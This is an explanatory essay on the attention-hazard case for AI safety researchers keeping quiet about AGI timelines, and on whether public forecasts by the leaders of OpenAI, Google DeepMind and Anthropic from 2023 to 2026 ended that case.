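# Did AI lab leaders' public claims about AGI end the case for safety researchers' silence?

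## What an attention hazard is, and why safety researchers kept quiet about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Before 2023, some AI safety researchers avoided saying in public that AGI might arrive soon, or explaining why they thought so. They worried that if investors and engineers came to believe AGI was within reach, more of them would try to build it, and it might arrive before anyone knew how to control it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this kind of danger an attention hazard, meaning a risk of harm from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public.

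Safety researchers' silence became harder to defend once the heads of the leading AI companies were telling the public that AGI was coming. According to the already-public argument, these statements ended the case for silence, because researchers can hardly give away what chief executives have announced. The main reply is that listeners discount what company leaders say about their own product, so a researcher with nothing to sell can still change minds. People can use that reply to argue for speaking, because a believable warning is worth giving, or for silence, because a believable claim can still start a rush to build AGI.

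A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The most relevant ones here are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline means within a few years. AGI has no agreed definition, so two people who both expect it in five years may be predicting quite different machines. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that experts use "AGI" in such different ways that the term tends to confuse. She prefers "human-level AI", a vaguer phrase that at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

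### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition covers risks, it can apply even when no harm follows. Convergence Analysis, a group that writes about existential risk, gives the example of publishing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that later proves safe. The group suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways in which knowledge can hurt people, and did not try to say how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a statement an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether someone should make it.

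Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so "AGI is near" qualifies only if AGI really is near. Yet a false alarm from a respected scientist could attract just as much money. Bostrom left out the harms of false information because many of them are obvious. The researchers who kept quiet mostly avoided this problem because they thought the claim was true, or at least likely enough to worry about.

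Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Someone with the right training who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and Bostrom noted that even a demonstration that a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from making an idea more prominent, even if the listener learns nothing that was not already in print.

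His example is defence against biological attack. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and faces a long search for the best one. If a country's experts constantly discuss defending against viruses, they tell that person that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at finding their country's worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

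For AGI, the details of how to train a particular model would be a data hazard, and a claim that some neglected method leads to AGI would be an idea hazard. The statement "I think AGI could be here within ten years" doesn't by itself reveal a method, so any danger it poses is mostly an attention hazard. The distinction is less clear when a researcher also gives reasons, because a good explanation of why AGI is near also partly explains how to build it. This is one reason a person might state a timeline but refuse to defend it in public.

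The AGI case also differs from the virus case. The attacker in Bostrom's example means to do harm, while an investor who reads that AGI is near wants a return and an engineer wants to work on something important. Bostrom's discussion of military research is a closer fit. He imagined a country that keeps inventing new weapons even though it is already far ahead of its rivals. Its secrets leak, perhaps faster as the gap widens, and its research may only "accelerate both countries' ascent of the military technology tree", possibly to levels where wars become more destructive, even if nobody wants that outcome. Researchers who kept quiet about AGI feared a similar acceleration among companies.

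### From attention to acceleration

The feared sequence runs as follows:

1. A person whom others find credible says that AGI may be only a few years away.
2. Investors, engineers or government officials who had given the prospect little thought begin to take it seriously.
3. Some of them act on it. Investors fund labs, engineers change fields, and officials decide that their country must not fall behind.
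4. With more money, talent and computing power, developers build more capable AI sooner than they otherwise would have. This is acceleration.
5. Safety researchers have less time to finish their work before AGI arrives.

The statement does harm only if every step holds. The least obvious step is the one from belief to action, where a person who hears a safety researcher's warning responds by building AGI. A full warning has two parts: AI could become extremely powerful soon, and building it carelessly could be a catastrophe. Speakers tend to begin with the power, because the danger makes little sense to anyone who hasn't accepted that first. Power is also much easier to grasp than the technical reasons why a system might escape its makers' control. The worry is that a listener who takes in only the first part learns that somebody is about to own an enormously valuable technology, and may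 well conclude that the owner should be his own company or country.

Attention could also slow AI development. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists publicity about the danger as one way to do this. If people broadly condemned dangerous AI work, she argued, their disapproval would affect which jobs researchers take, what policies labs adopt and what laws countries pass. Her essay also contains evidence that attention works in both directions. Grace counts herself among the people whom Bostrom and other early writers persuaded to worry about AI, so publicity did recruit people to work on safety. She also observes that many people from the AI safety community went on to work on making AI more capable, and that some ended up running organisations that do so. Neither observation shows how large the effect was, but the second is evidence that the feared sequence has actually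 happened.

The sequence also depends on time being valuable, and Grace gives several reasons to think it is. Safety research and policy work continue each year, so an extra year means more of both. Relations between governments change often enough that an agreement that is impossible now may be possible later, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Grace also notes that each year of delay adds eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. She was writing about deliberate delay, but the same reasoning applies to a year lost to acceleration.

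Grace herself sets out several objections to this step. Safety work may be far more productive when researchers have advanced systems to study, so losing early years would matter less than losing later ones. Rapid progress now might use up resources that would otherwise have sped up progress later, so the most powerful systems would arrive at about the same time. Some people have also argued that advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity, so its early arrival would shorten the time people are exposed to them. Grace thought the considerations about timing could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis. A researcher who accepts these objections has much less reason to keep quiet, even if publicity does speed AI up.

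### What restraint looked like before 2023

In the circles Grace knew, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, but "Don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular rule. She stressed that she was describing one corner of a large community. Keeping quiet about timelines was a natural way to follow the rule, though clear examples of people doing so to avoid drawing attention to AGI are harder to find than one might expect.

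The closest example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was among the first organisations to work on AI safety. Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described working there as a researcher between 2015 and 2017. Around the beginning of 2017, she recalls, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. Taylor disagreed. People around her worked hard to convince her that AGI was probably coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even "in the abstract". When she considered writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject among her peers would bring AI sooner.

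The objection was almost entirely to drawing attention to AGI by discussing it. Taylor had no new algorithm to reveal, and she doubted that AGI was close, so her post might well have made readers less excited about it. But this is one person's recollection, published about four years after the events, when she had come to see MIRI's culture as harmful. She does not name the people who discouraged her or say how many of them shared the view. She later published forecasting work of the same kind and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

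MIRI's formal secrecy policy is better documented but easier to misread. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that MIRI's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Some of the reasons were about working conditions. MIRI's researchers wanted to spend their time on new results instead of explaining half-formed ones, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they did not have to check whether an idea was dangerous before thinking about it.

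The remaining reason was a different kind of hazard from Taylor's. MIRI was trying to work out basic concepts for describing how an AI system could pursue goals safely, and its staff could not tell in advance what else those concepts might be good for. The concepts might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Or they might resemble probability theory, which nobody strictly needs in order to run an image classifier but which was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. If MIRI's results turned out like probability theory, publishing them could help people build more capable AI, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms.

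The same announcement shows that the policy had little to do with hiding a belief that AGI was near. MIRI stated openly that many of its staff considered short timelines "at least plausible" and that they disagreed among themselves. It added that leaking useful ideas was less of a worry if timelines were short, because other developers would not have time to turn the ideas into products. It also called well-aimed outreach potentially very valuable, said that enough other people were already doing it, and did not describe publicity as harmful. The 2018 policy is therefore not good evidence that MIRI kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to AGI. By 2024 the institute had changed course. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of technical safety research and set out to persuade major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

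A request by Ajeya Cotra in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) could similarly be misread as caution about attention. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had built a quantitative model of when AI might transform the world. She asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the numbers were still changing, that there might be errors, and that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She had made the full draft and the model's code available to any reader of a public forum. She may also have been worried about an attention hazard, but she didn't mention one in her note.

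That leaves a thin written record. It would probably be thin even if the practice had been common, because anyone who stayed silent to avoid drawing attention to AGI had the same reason not to publish an essay explaining why. Taylor ran into a similar problem, because the pressure not to discuss timelines also made it hard to discuss the pressure. The lack of documents is only weak evidence that restraint was rare, but it doesn't support the claim that restraint was widespread either.

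### Other reasons for the same silence

The argument that lab leaders have already made AGI a public topic applies to researchers who kept quiet because they thought the public had not yet noticed the idea. It does not address researchers' other reasons for saying nothing about AGI.

Fear of looking foolish is probably the most familiar of the other motives. Bostrom treats it as a "signaling hazard", a risk from what a statement reveals, or seems to reveal, about the person making it. Some subjects attract cranks, and serious academics avoid them for fear of being taken for one. Researchers may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations, and society may lose important work because its ablest people choose safer topics or use needless formalism that cranks find hard to imitate. Someone who kept quiet about AGI for this reason was protecting their career. Chief executives who talk about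 AGI may well make the subject more respectable and so easier for such a person to discuss, but whether speaking speeds up AI is a separate question.

Loyalty is a different kind of reason for silence. Grace reports a common view that campaigning for slower AI would be "defecting" against researchers at AI companies. Many of them were friends of people in AI safety, and their goodwill helped get safety taken seriously inside the labs. Grace rejects the word, arguing that many of those researchers also think AI could be catastrophic, so a call for caution serves their interests too. She was writing about the near-taboo on proposals to slow AI down, and forecasting AGI is less contentious. But a researcher who doesn't want to embarrass friends at a lab still has some reason to avoid both, no matter how often the lab itself talks about AGI.

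Confidentiality agreements can silence people who would otherwise be glad to talk, including those who no longer see any danger in attention. Taylor mentions an agreement that MIRI members had been pressured to sign years earlier in connection with a legal dispute, though nobody pressed her to sign one. During her time there, researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, and executives discouraged her from revealing things that would hurt the organisation's "brand". She describes these pressures alongside the warning that a blog post about timelines could bring AI sooner. An outsider who saw only that MIRI's staff said little in 2017 could not have told which of these reasons explained it.

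## What the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said, 2023 to 2026

The already-public argument depends on what company leaders told the public. A chief executive who talks about AGI may be making any of four claims: that AGI is the company's aim, that AGI is possible, that the company knows how to build it, or that it will arrive by a certain date. These are easy to confuse, but some reveal much more than others. OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote on his blog that the founders started it because they believed AGI was possible, and that at the time "very few people cared" (Altman, 2025).

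The researchers who kept quiet were mainly withholding their estimate of when AGI would arrive, and sometimes their reasons for it. A company can say for years that it aims to build AGI without giving a date. It can even know how to build AGI and still be far from having it, just as an engineer may know how to dig a tunnel that would take twenty years and cost more than anyone will pay.

Forecasts that give a date also vary in certainty. "As soon as 2027" is the early end of a range, "a 50% chance by 2028" is the middle of one, and "it will arrive by 2029" is close to a certain prediction. People often drop these distinctions when they repeat someone else's forecast, and at least once a company dropped them when summarising its own.

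### 2023: an aim, then the first dates

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, less than three months after the company released ChatGPT. He defined AGI loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Most of the post explains how the company planned to do this. It would release stronger and stronger systems one at a time, so that people could get used to them, and would become more cautious as the systems came closer to AGI.

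Altman treated AGI as possible but not certain. He described what might follow "if AGI is successfully created" and warned that "our current progress could hit a wall". He did not commit to a timeline, writing that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future".

Altman said he would prefer AGI to come early and then improve slowly, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought this safest. If AGI came late, the world would have accumulated more computing power, and the first system might improve very suddenly by using it all. He also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. On this view, acceleration could make AGI safer, and the fear that motivates restraint would be misplaced.

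OpenAI has since marked part of the post as out of date. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* carries an October 2025 notice about the change in the company's legal structure. The notice does not mention Altman's remarks on AGI.

A safety researcher who wrote in March 2023 that AGI was perhaps five years away would therefore have said something Altman had declined to say. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives little support to the argument that such claims were already public, far less than the statements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025.

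Twelve days after Altman's post, Anthropic gave a tentative timeline in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, starting "perhaps in the coming decade". It also wrote that simple extrapolation suggested AI systems might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within ten years, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

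Anthropic also gave its reasons. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every three or four months. In 2019 several of the company's future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and is trained on more data. At the time they could still name abilities that scaling might not produce, such as logical reasoning, long-term memory and the handling of images as well as text. By 2023 models had gained some of these abilities. Training a model also cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so developers could still spend much more.

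This revealed more than a timeline alone would have, because it amounted to advice to build larger models. That advice was hardly secret, since the founders had published their scaling laws years earlier. They also acknowledged that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that their work on AI might have biased them.

Anthropic's motto had been "show, don't tell", but it wrote that a statement now felt timely because "more people have become aware of AI progress". It was applying a small version of the already-public argument to itself. Anthropic still held back in other ways. It generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems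 had narrowed.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave a similar range at a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". He saw no reason for progress to slow down and thought it might speed up.

Later that month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The forecast was very tentative, but it described something well beyond what most people mean by AGI. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and argued that the prospect of it called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects,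 much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear ones.

The wording was stronger by July, when Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", though it seemed far off. In a footnote, they acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the speed of development and explained that they had chosen to prepare for the harder case. The post was partly a recruitment notice, inviting machine learning experts who had never worked on safety to switch fields. It used a short timeline to draw talent into safety work, whereas people who practised restraint had worried about talent flowing the other way. Leike was a safety researcher, so by the middle of 2023 at least one safety researcher was publicly stating a short timeline under a frontier lab's name.

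Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave the most specific forecast. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he gave "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028", but added that he would not be surprised if it took longer.

Legg's estimate had moved by roughly a year over twelve years of rapid change in AI. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. The median of such a curve, the date with even odds, lies between the two, here at about 2027.

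Legg traced the forecast to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to believe that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, rewarding anyone who found algorithms that could exploit them. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

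Legg's blog post makes it harder to say when the claim became public. In 2011, anyone could read a DeepMind founder's predicted date for AGI, but few people seem to have noticed the idea for many years. Legg described AGI as "a fringe term not that long ago".

### "We know how to build AGI"

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added that it might take longer. Two thousand days from that date is March 2030 and four thousand is September 2035, so the phrase covers a wide range of dates, though it sounds rather close. The next day, Morris (2024) reported the claim to a business audience in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. The headline conveyed the uncertainty with "could" but left out the warning about delay.

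Altman made his best-known claim in *Reflections*, an essay he posted at the start of January 2025. He wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", with the qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date for AGI and predicted only that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025. He also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know".

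The qualifier probably refers to OpenAI's older definition. In its coverage of the essay, TIME noted that the company had historically described AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is a demanding standard, because it covers an enormous range of jobs. But "traditionally" also suggests that Altman had begun to think of AGI as a milestone on the way to something larger, and he went on to say that OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Readers could conclude either that OpenAI was about to meet a very demanding standard or that it no longer considered the standard demanding.

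Altman's claim to know how to build AGI may be more useful to a competitor than a predicted date. He described no method, so the claim contains nothing that Bostrom would have called a data hazard. But a rival that believed him would conclude that the remaining obstacles were engineering and money, with no unknown breakthrough required. That makes the claim closer to what Bostrom called an idea hazard.

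Two weeks later, on 20 January, Altman wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said that OpenAI was not about to deploy AGI the following month, "nor have we built it", and that people should cut their expectations "100x". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that fans had read teasers from OpenAI employees as signs that the company had secretly achieved AGI.

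Altman denied that OpenAI had AGI, which he had never claimed, but did not retract his statement that it knew how to build one. It is also hard to say what cutting an expectation a hundredfold would mean in years. A remark by Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, is harder to reconcile with *Reflections*. Three days before Altman's post, Brown had written that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". A company can be confident of solving its remaining problems, but that is a weaker claim than already knowing how. Nolan also placed the "few thousand days" line in the January essay, although Altman had written it the previous September, so readers of her article would have seen a claim about know-how and a claim about dates as one announcement.

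In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is easier to satisfy than outperforming people at most valuable work. In a footnote, he said he did not intend to change the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its main partner. The meaning of "AGI" had commercial consequences for OpenAI, which is one reason to read the company's qualifiers closely.

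In the same essay, Altman argued for spending more. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which means that each equal improvement costs a multiple of the one before. If one improvement takes $1 billion, for example, the next may take $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. That alone would be a reason to stop at some point, but Altman added that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps. If both claims are right, the value eventually exceeds the cost. He offered no measurements for the claim about value, on which the argument depends, and concluded that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Safety researchers who kept quiet had worried that investors might draw this conclusion from a stray remark about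 timelines, but Altman published it himself.

### Anthropic's forecast to the US government

Anthropic was more specific about dates. On 6 March 2025 it answered a White House office's request for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a person can, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. This standard is higher than matching people at most cognitive work, so anyone who expects powerful AI in 2027 should also expect AGI by then.

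Anthropic made two forecasts of different strength in the submission. On the first page it stated that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means before January 2029. On the second page it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The forecasts are consistent if the second gives the earliest likely date and the first gives the latest.

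On its website Anthropic summarised the submission in firmer language: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary changed "could" to "will" and narrowed the range to its early end, leaving out most of 2027. The company credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had been more careful there, writing that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Within five months, the company was presenting that possibility as its expectation. Neither version's forecast period had ended by early December 2026.

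Anthropic wanted to persuade the government to act. Some of its requests would help with safety, including government tests of whether AI models could help make biological weapons. To keep the United States ahead, it also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and 50 gigawatts of new electric power for the AI industry by 2027, and urged officials to treat the technology as "a critical national asset". Safety researchers had feared that officials would take the forecast as a reason to race, and Anthropic gave officials both the forecast and that reason in one document.

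### How the dates moved, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind was more tentative that spring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its technical paper of April 2025, describes the timing as highly uncertain but finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. The researchers needed such an assumption to plan, because a safety method that takes ten years to develop is of little use if the systems arrive in five. A planner can prepare for 2030 while thinking a later date more likely.

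Hassabis was a little more cautious than his company's paper. In June 2025 he told Wired that Google DeepMind was "dead on track" to create AGI, possibly in the next five to ten years, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2023 he had forecast AGI by 2033 at the latest, so his new range of 2030 to 2035 was no earlier, despite two years of progress.

Altman used much bolder language in the same month. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, describing humanity as "close to building digital superintelligence". As in *Reflections*, his confidence was mostly about know-how. He believed that the least likely part of the work was over and that most of the path ahead was "now lit". He gave dates only for narrower abilities. Systems that could work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots able to do real-world tasks might follow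 in 2027.

He finally gave a date with confidence in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), which he wrote for the company's anniversary on 11 December. He believed that in ten more years OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence". That puts the date at December 2035, close to the later end of "a few thousand days". He had hardly changed his date in fifteen months, but he now called the outcome "almost certain" rather than "possible".

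Legg also kept his date, but he was clearer about what he was predicting. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he again gave even odds for 2028, this time for "minimal AGI". He defined this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Under a test he proposed, a system would qualify if it passed all the typical human tasks and teams with full access to it could not find a weak point after months of searching. People who disagree about whether 2028 is too early or too late may be thinking of different levels of AGI.

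Hassabis sharply shortened his AGI forecast in 2026. At a Stanford business school event in the middle of the year, he expected AGI in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. By October he had told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI could appear by 2028 or 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported the interview and noted that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gave Hassabis's definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In sixteen months, the latest date in his range had moved from 2035 to 2029. He had long been the most conservative of the three chief executives, so this change is more informative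 than another bold statement from Altman would be.

In September 2026, OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* said that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is a goal, so missing it would show that the company had been too ambitious, but not necessarily that it had forecast badly. An automated AI researcher would be narrower than AGI, but it might matter more than most milestones because, as Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity*, progress would be much faster if AI could help people do ten years of research in one year.

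In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring AI companies to be more open about risks, reasoning that evidence should come before stricter rules. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation like the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. That argument does not depend on a date for AGI, so a reader who rejects every forecast could still accept it.

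In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The policy applies if a speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR, an independent evaluator, had published its own assessment five days earlier. The filing gives no date for AGI, but it concerns the speed at which AI is improving, and a company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal penalties.

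| Date | Speaker | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Altman, for OpenAI | AGI should benefit everyone; progress "could hit a wall" | Aim; possible |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic | AI may match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade | Possible; hedged date |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI in a few years, "maybe within a decade" | Hedged date |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | "Conceivable" that AI exceeds experts in most domains within ten years | Hedged date |
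| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Hedged date |
| Oct 2023 | Legg | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Date with odds |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Hedged date |
| Early Jan 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Know-how |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Altman | OpenAI has not built AGI; cut expectations "100x" | Denial of a rumour |
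| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, to the government | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Hedged date |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, on its website | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Firm date |
| Apr 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | Powerful AI plausible by 2030 | Hedged date |
| June 2025 | Hassabis | AGI possibly in five to ten years | Hedged date |
| June 2025 | Altman | Humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence" | Know-how; no year |
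| Dec 2025 | Altman | Superintelligence "almost certain" within ten years | Firm date |
| Mid-2026 | Hassabis | AGI around 2030, give or take a year | Date |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Aim with a date |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | AGI could appear by 2028 or 2029 | Date |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met | Pace of progress; no AGI date |

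## The argument that silence no longer protected anything

In 2015 a safety researcher who kept quiet about AGI could reasonably hope that few investors were thinking about it. After the lab leaders' forecasts, that hope was much harder to sustain. Written out in full, the already-public argument runs:

1. The only good reason for restraint was to keep attention away from AGI.
2. Lab leaders have since drawn that attention themselves.
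3. One more voice therefore adds no hazard.
4. Silence has costs.
5. So researchers should say in public when they think AGI may arrive, and why.

People who use the argument rarely state all five steps, and usually just say that the secret is out before going straight to the conclusion. The weakest part is the inference that public attention leaves no hazard, because a public subject can still become more prominent.

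### A strong version and a moderate one

The argument has a strong version, in which one more researcher saying that AGI is near adds no expected harm, and a moderate version, in which it adds some, but less than the expected benefit.

If speaking does no harm, any benefit is enough to justify it. The strong version of the argument therefore requires only that silence have some drawback, but its other premises must be exactly right. Lab leaders must have reached and convinced everyone who might act on the news. Otherwise, researchers who speak could still excite some investor or minister. Avoiding attention must also have been the only reason for restraint. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement still has a reason to keep quiet, even after every lab's chief executive has spoken.

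The moderate version can hold even if some of this is only partly true. A researcher can weigh a confidentiality agreement along with everything else, and can admit that a few investors haven't heard the news. But the moderate version does depend on silence doing harm, and on at least a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a well-known researcher's forecast would bring AGI forward by one day. That would refute the strong version, but the moderate version would still hold if the forecast also led to safety work or legislation worth more than the lost day.

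The benefit of speaking may also shrink for the same reason as the hazard. If nobody notices one more person saying that AGI is near, the statement doesn't warn anyone either. Someone who holds the strong version of the argument has to explain why investors would ignore the researcher while voters, officials or other scientists would listen. One plausible explanation is that investors have already heard Altman and many voters haven't. Another is that the researcher has something to add, such as an account of the danger or reasons that other people can check. But a researcher who adds something new is doing more than repeating chief executives, so pointing out that they spoke first is no longer a complete defence.

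### How people have used it

The argument is older than most of the lab leaders' forecasts. In 2020 the moderators of LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write, promoted a post about an AI "overhang", a situation in which developers could already build far more powerful systems just by spending more. Someone asked why promoting the post wasn't an information hazard. The moderator who answered thought the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, so holding the post back would hardly change how many people believed it, while a clear write-up could help people coordinate. The post had also done well on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, so the idea was already more or less public. Promoting it on LessWrong mostly brought it to people who already worried about safety, who would lose the most without it.

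This was the moderate version, with some attention to who would be reading. The moderator also said that somebody else would soon write about the same subject and probably say less about safety. People often leave this out of the argument, but anyone who expects it has a reason to write first, even if the subject isn't public yet.

In February 2023, employees of Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that there was a significant probability of AGI within five years and that a race to build it had already started. They cited the labs' mission statements as evidence of the race. But they decided to publish because the people they told about their views were reliably surprised. The labs had announced their aim publicly, but few people had drawn the conclusion, and Conjecture's staff would have had much less reason to write if everyone had.

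They also invited readers to say whether any major obstacles to AGI remained, but asked them not to say what the obstacles were. They had stopped worrying about the attention hazard but still worried about the idea hazard. One reader, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, withheld a guess about the main remaining obstacle as asked, then named it after somebody else published a long post on it, seeing no further point in secrecy. The already-public argument is stronger for specific ideas than for attention. Once an idea is in print, repeating it tells a competitor very little, whereas a second respected person taking AGI seriously may still persuade someone.

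The bluntest statement of the argument is probably *Just Pivot to AI: The secret is out*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It dates from March 2023 at the earliest, since it quotes Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. The secret was the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers could take AI beyond human intelligence mainly by making existing kinds of models larger. The writer noted that the evidence had been public for some time without convincing many people, and that Meta's AI researchers were convinced only after ChatGPT. While few people believed the hypothesis, the writer considered anything that might convince more of them "extremely risky, and imo very unethical". By the time of the essay, the writer argued, "the secret is pretty much out", an arms race had begun, and the companies already in it would soon convince many of the important remaining doubters.

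The writer used this argument to justify working on AI as well as talking about it. After years of telling people to stay out of AI, the writer now approved of "cool AI projects", because such projects could no longer reveal much. The writer still thought research on making models more capable at OpenAI or Anthropic was probably bad, since one big technical advance could greatly shorten the time left. The essay leaves unclear whether a cool project means applying existing AI or developing new abilities, and a reader asked which was meant.

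*Just Pivot to AI* shows how much the argument could justify. If "the secret is out" permits a researcher to publish a forecast, it seems to permit an exciting demonstration or a start-up as well. Someone who accepts the argument for forecasts but not for start-ups has to explain how they differ. The obvious difference is that a forecast with a warning does some good that a start-up doesn't, but appealing to it means weighing harms against benefits, as in the moderate version. In the strong version, only the hazard matters and the hazard is zero, so it is hard to find a reason to object to the start-up.

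MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation whose staff gave up restraint for this reason. Gretta Duleba, the head of its communications team, described the change in the comments on *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (October 2023). She wrote that "Don't talk too much about how powerful AI could get" had long been a prevailing view at MIRI, on the grounds that such talk would excite other people and make them go faster. She said many of her colleagues now thought AI had attracted so much energy and attention that it was "too late for keeping silent to be helpful".

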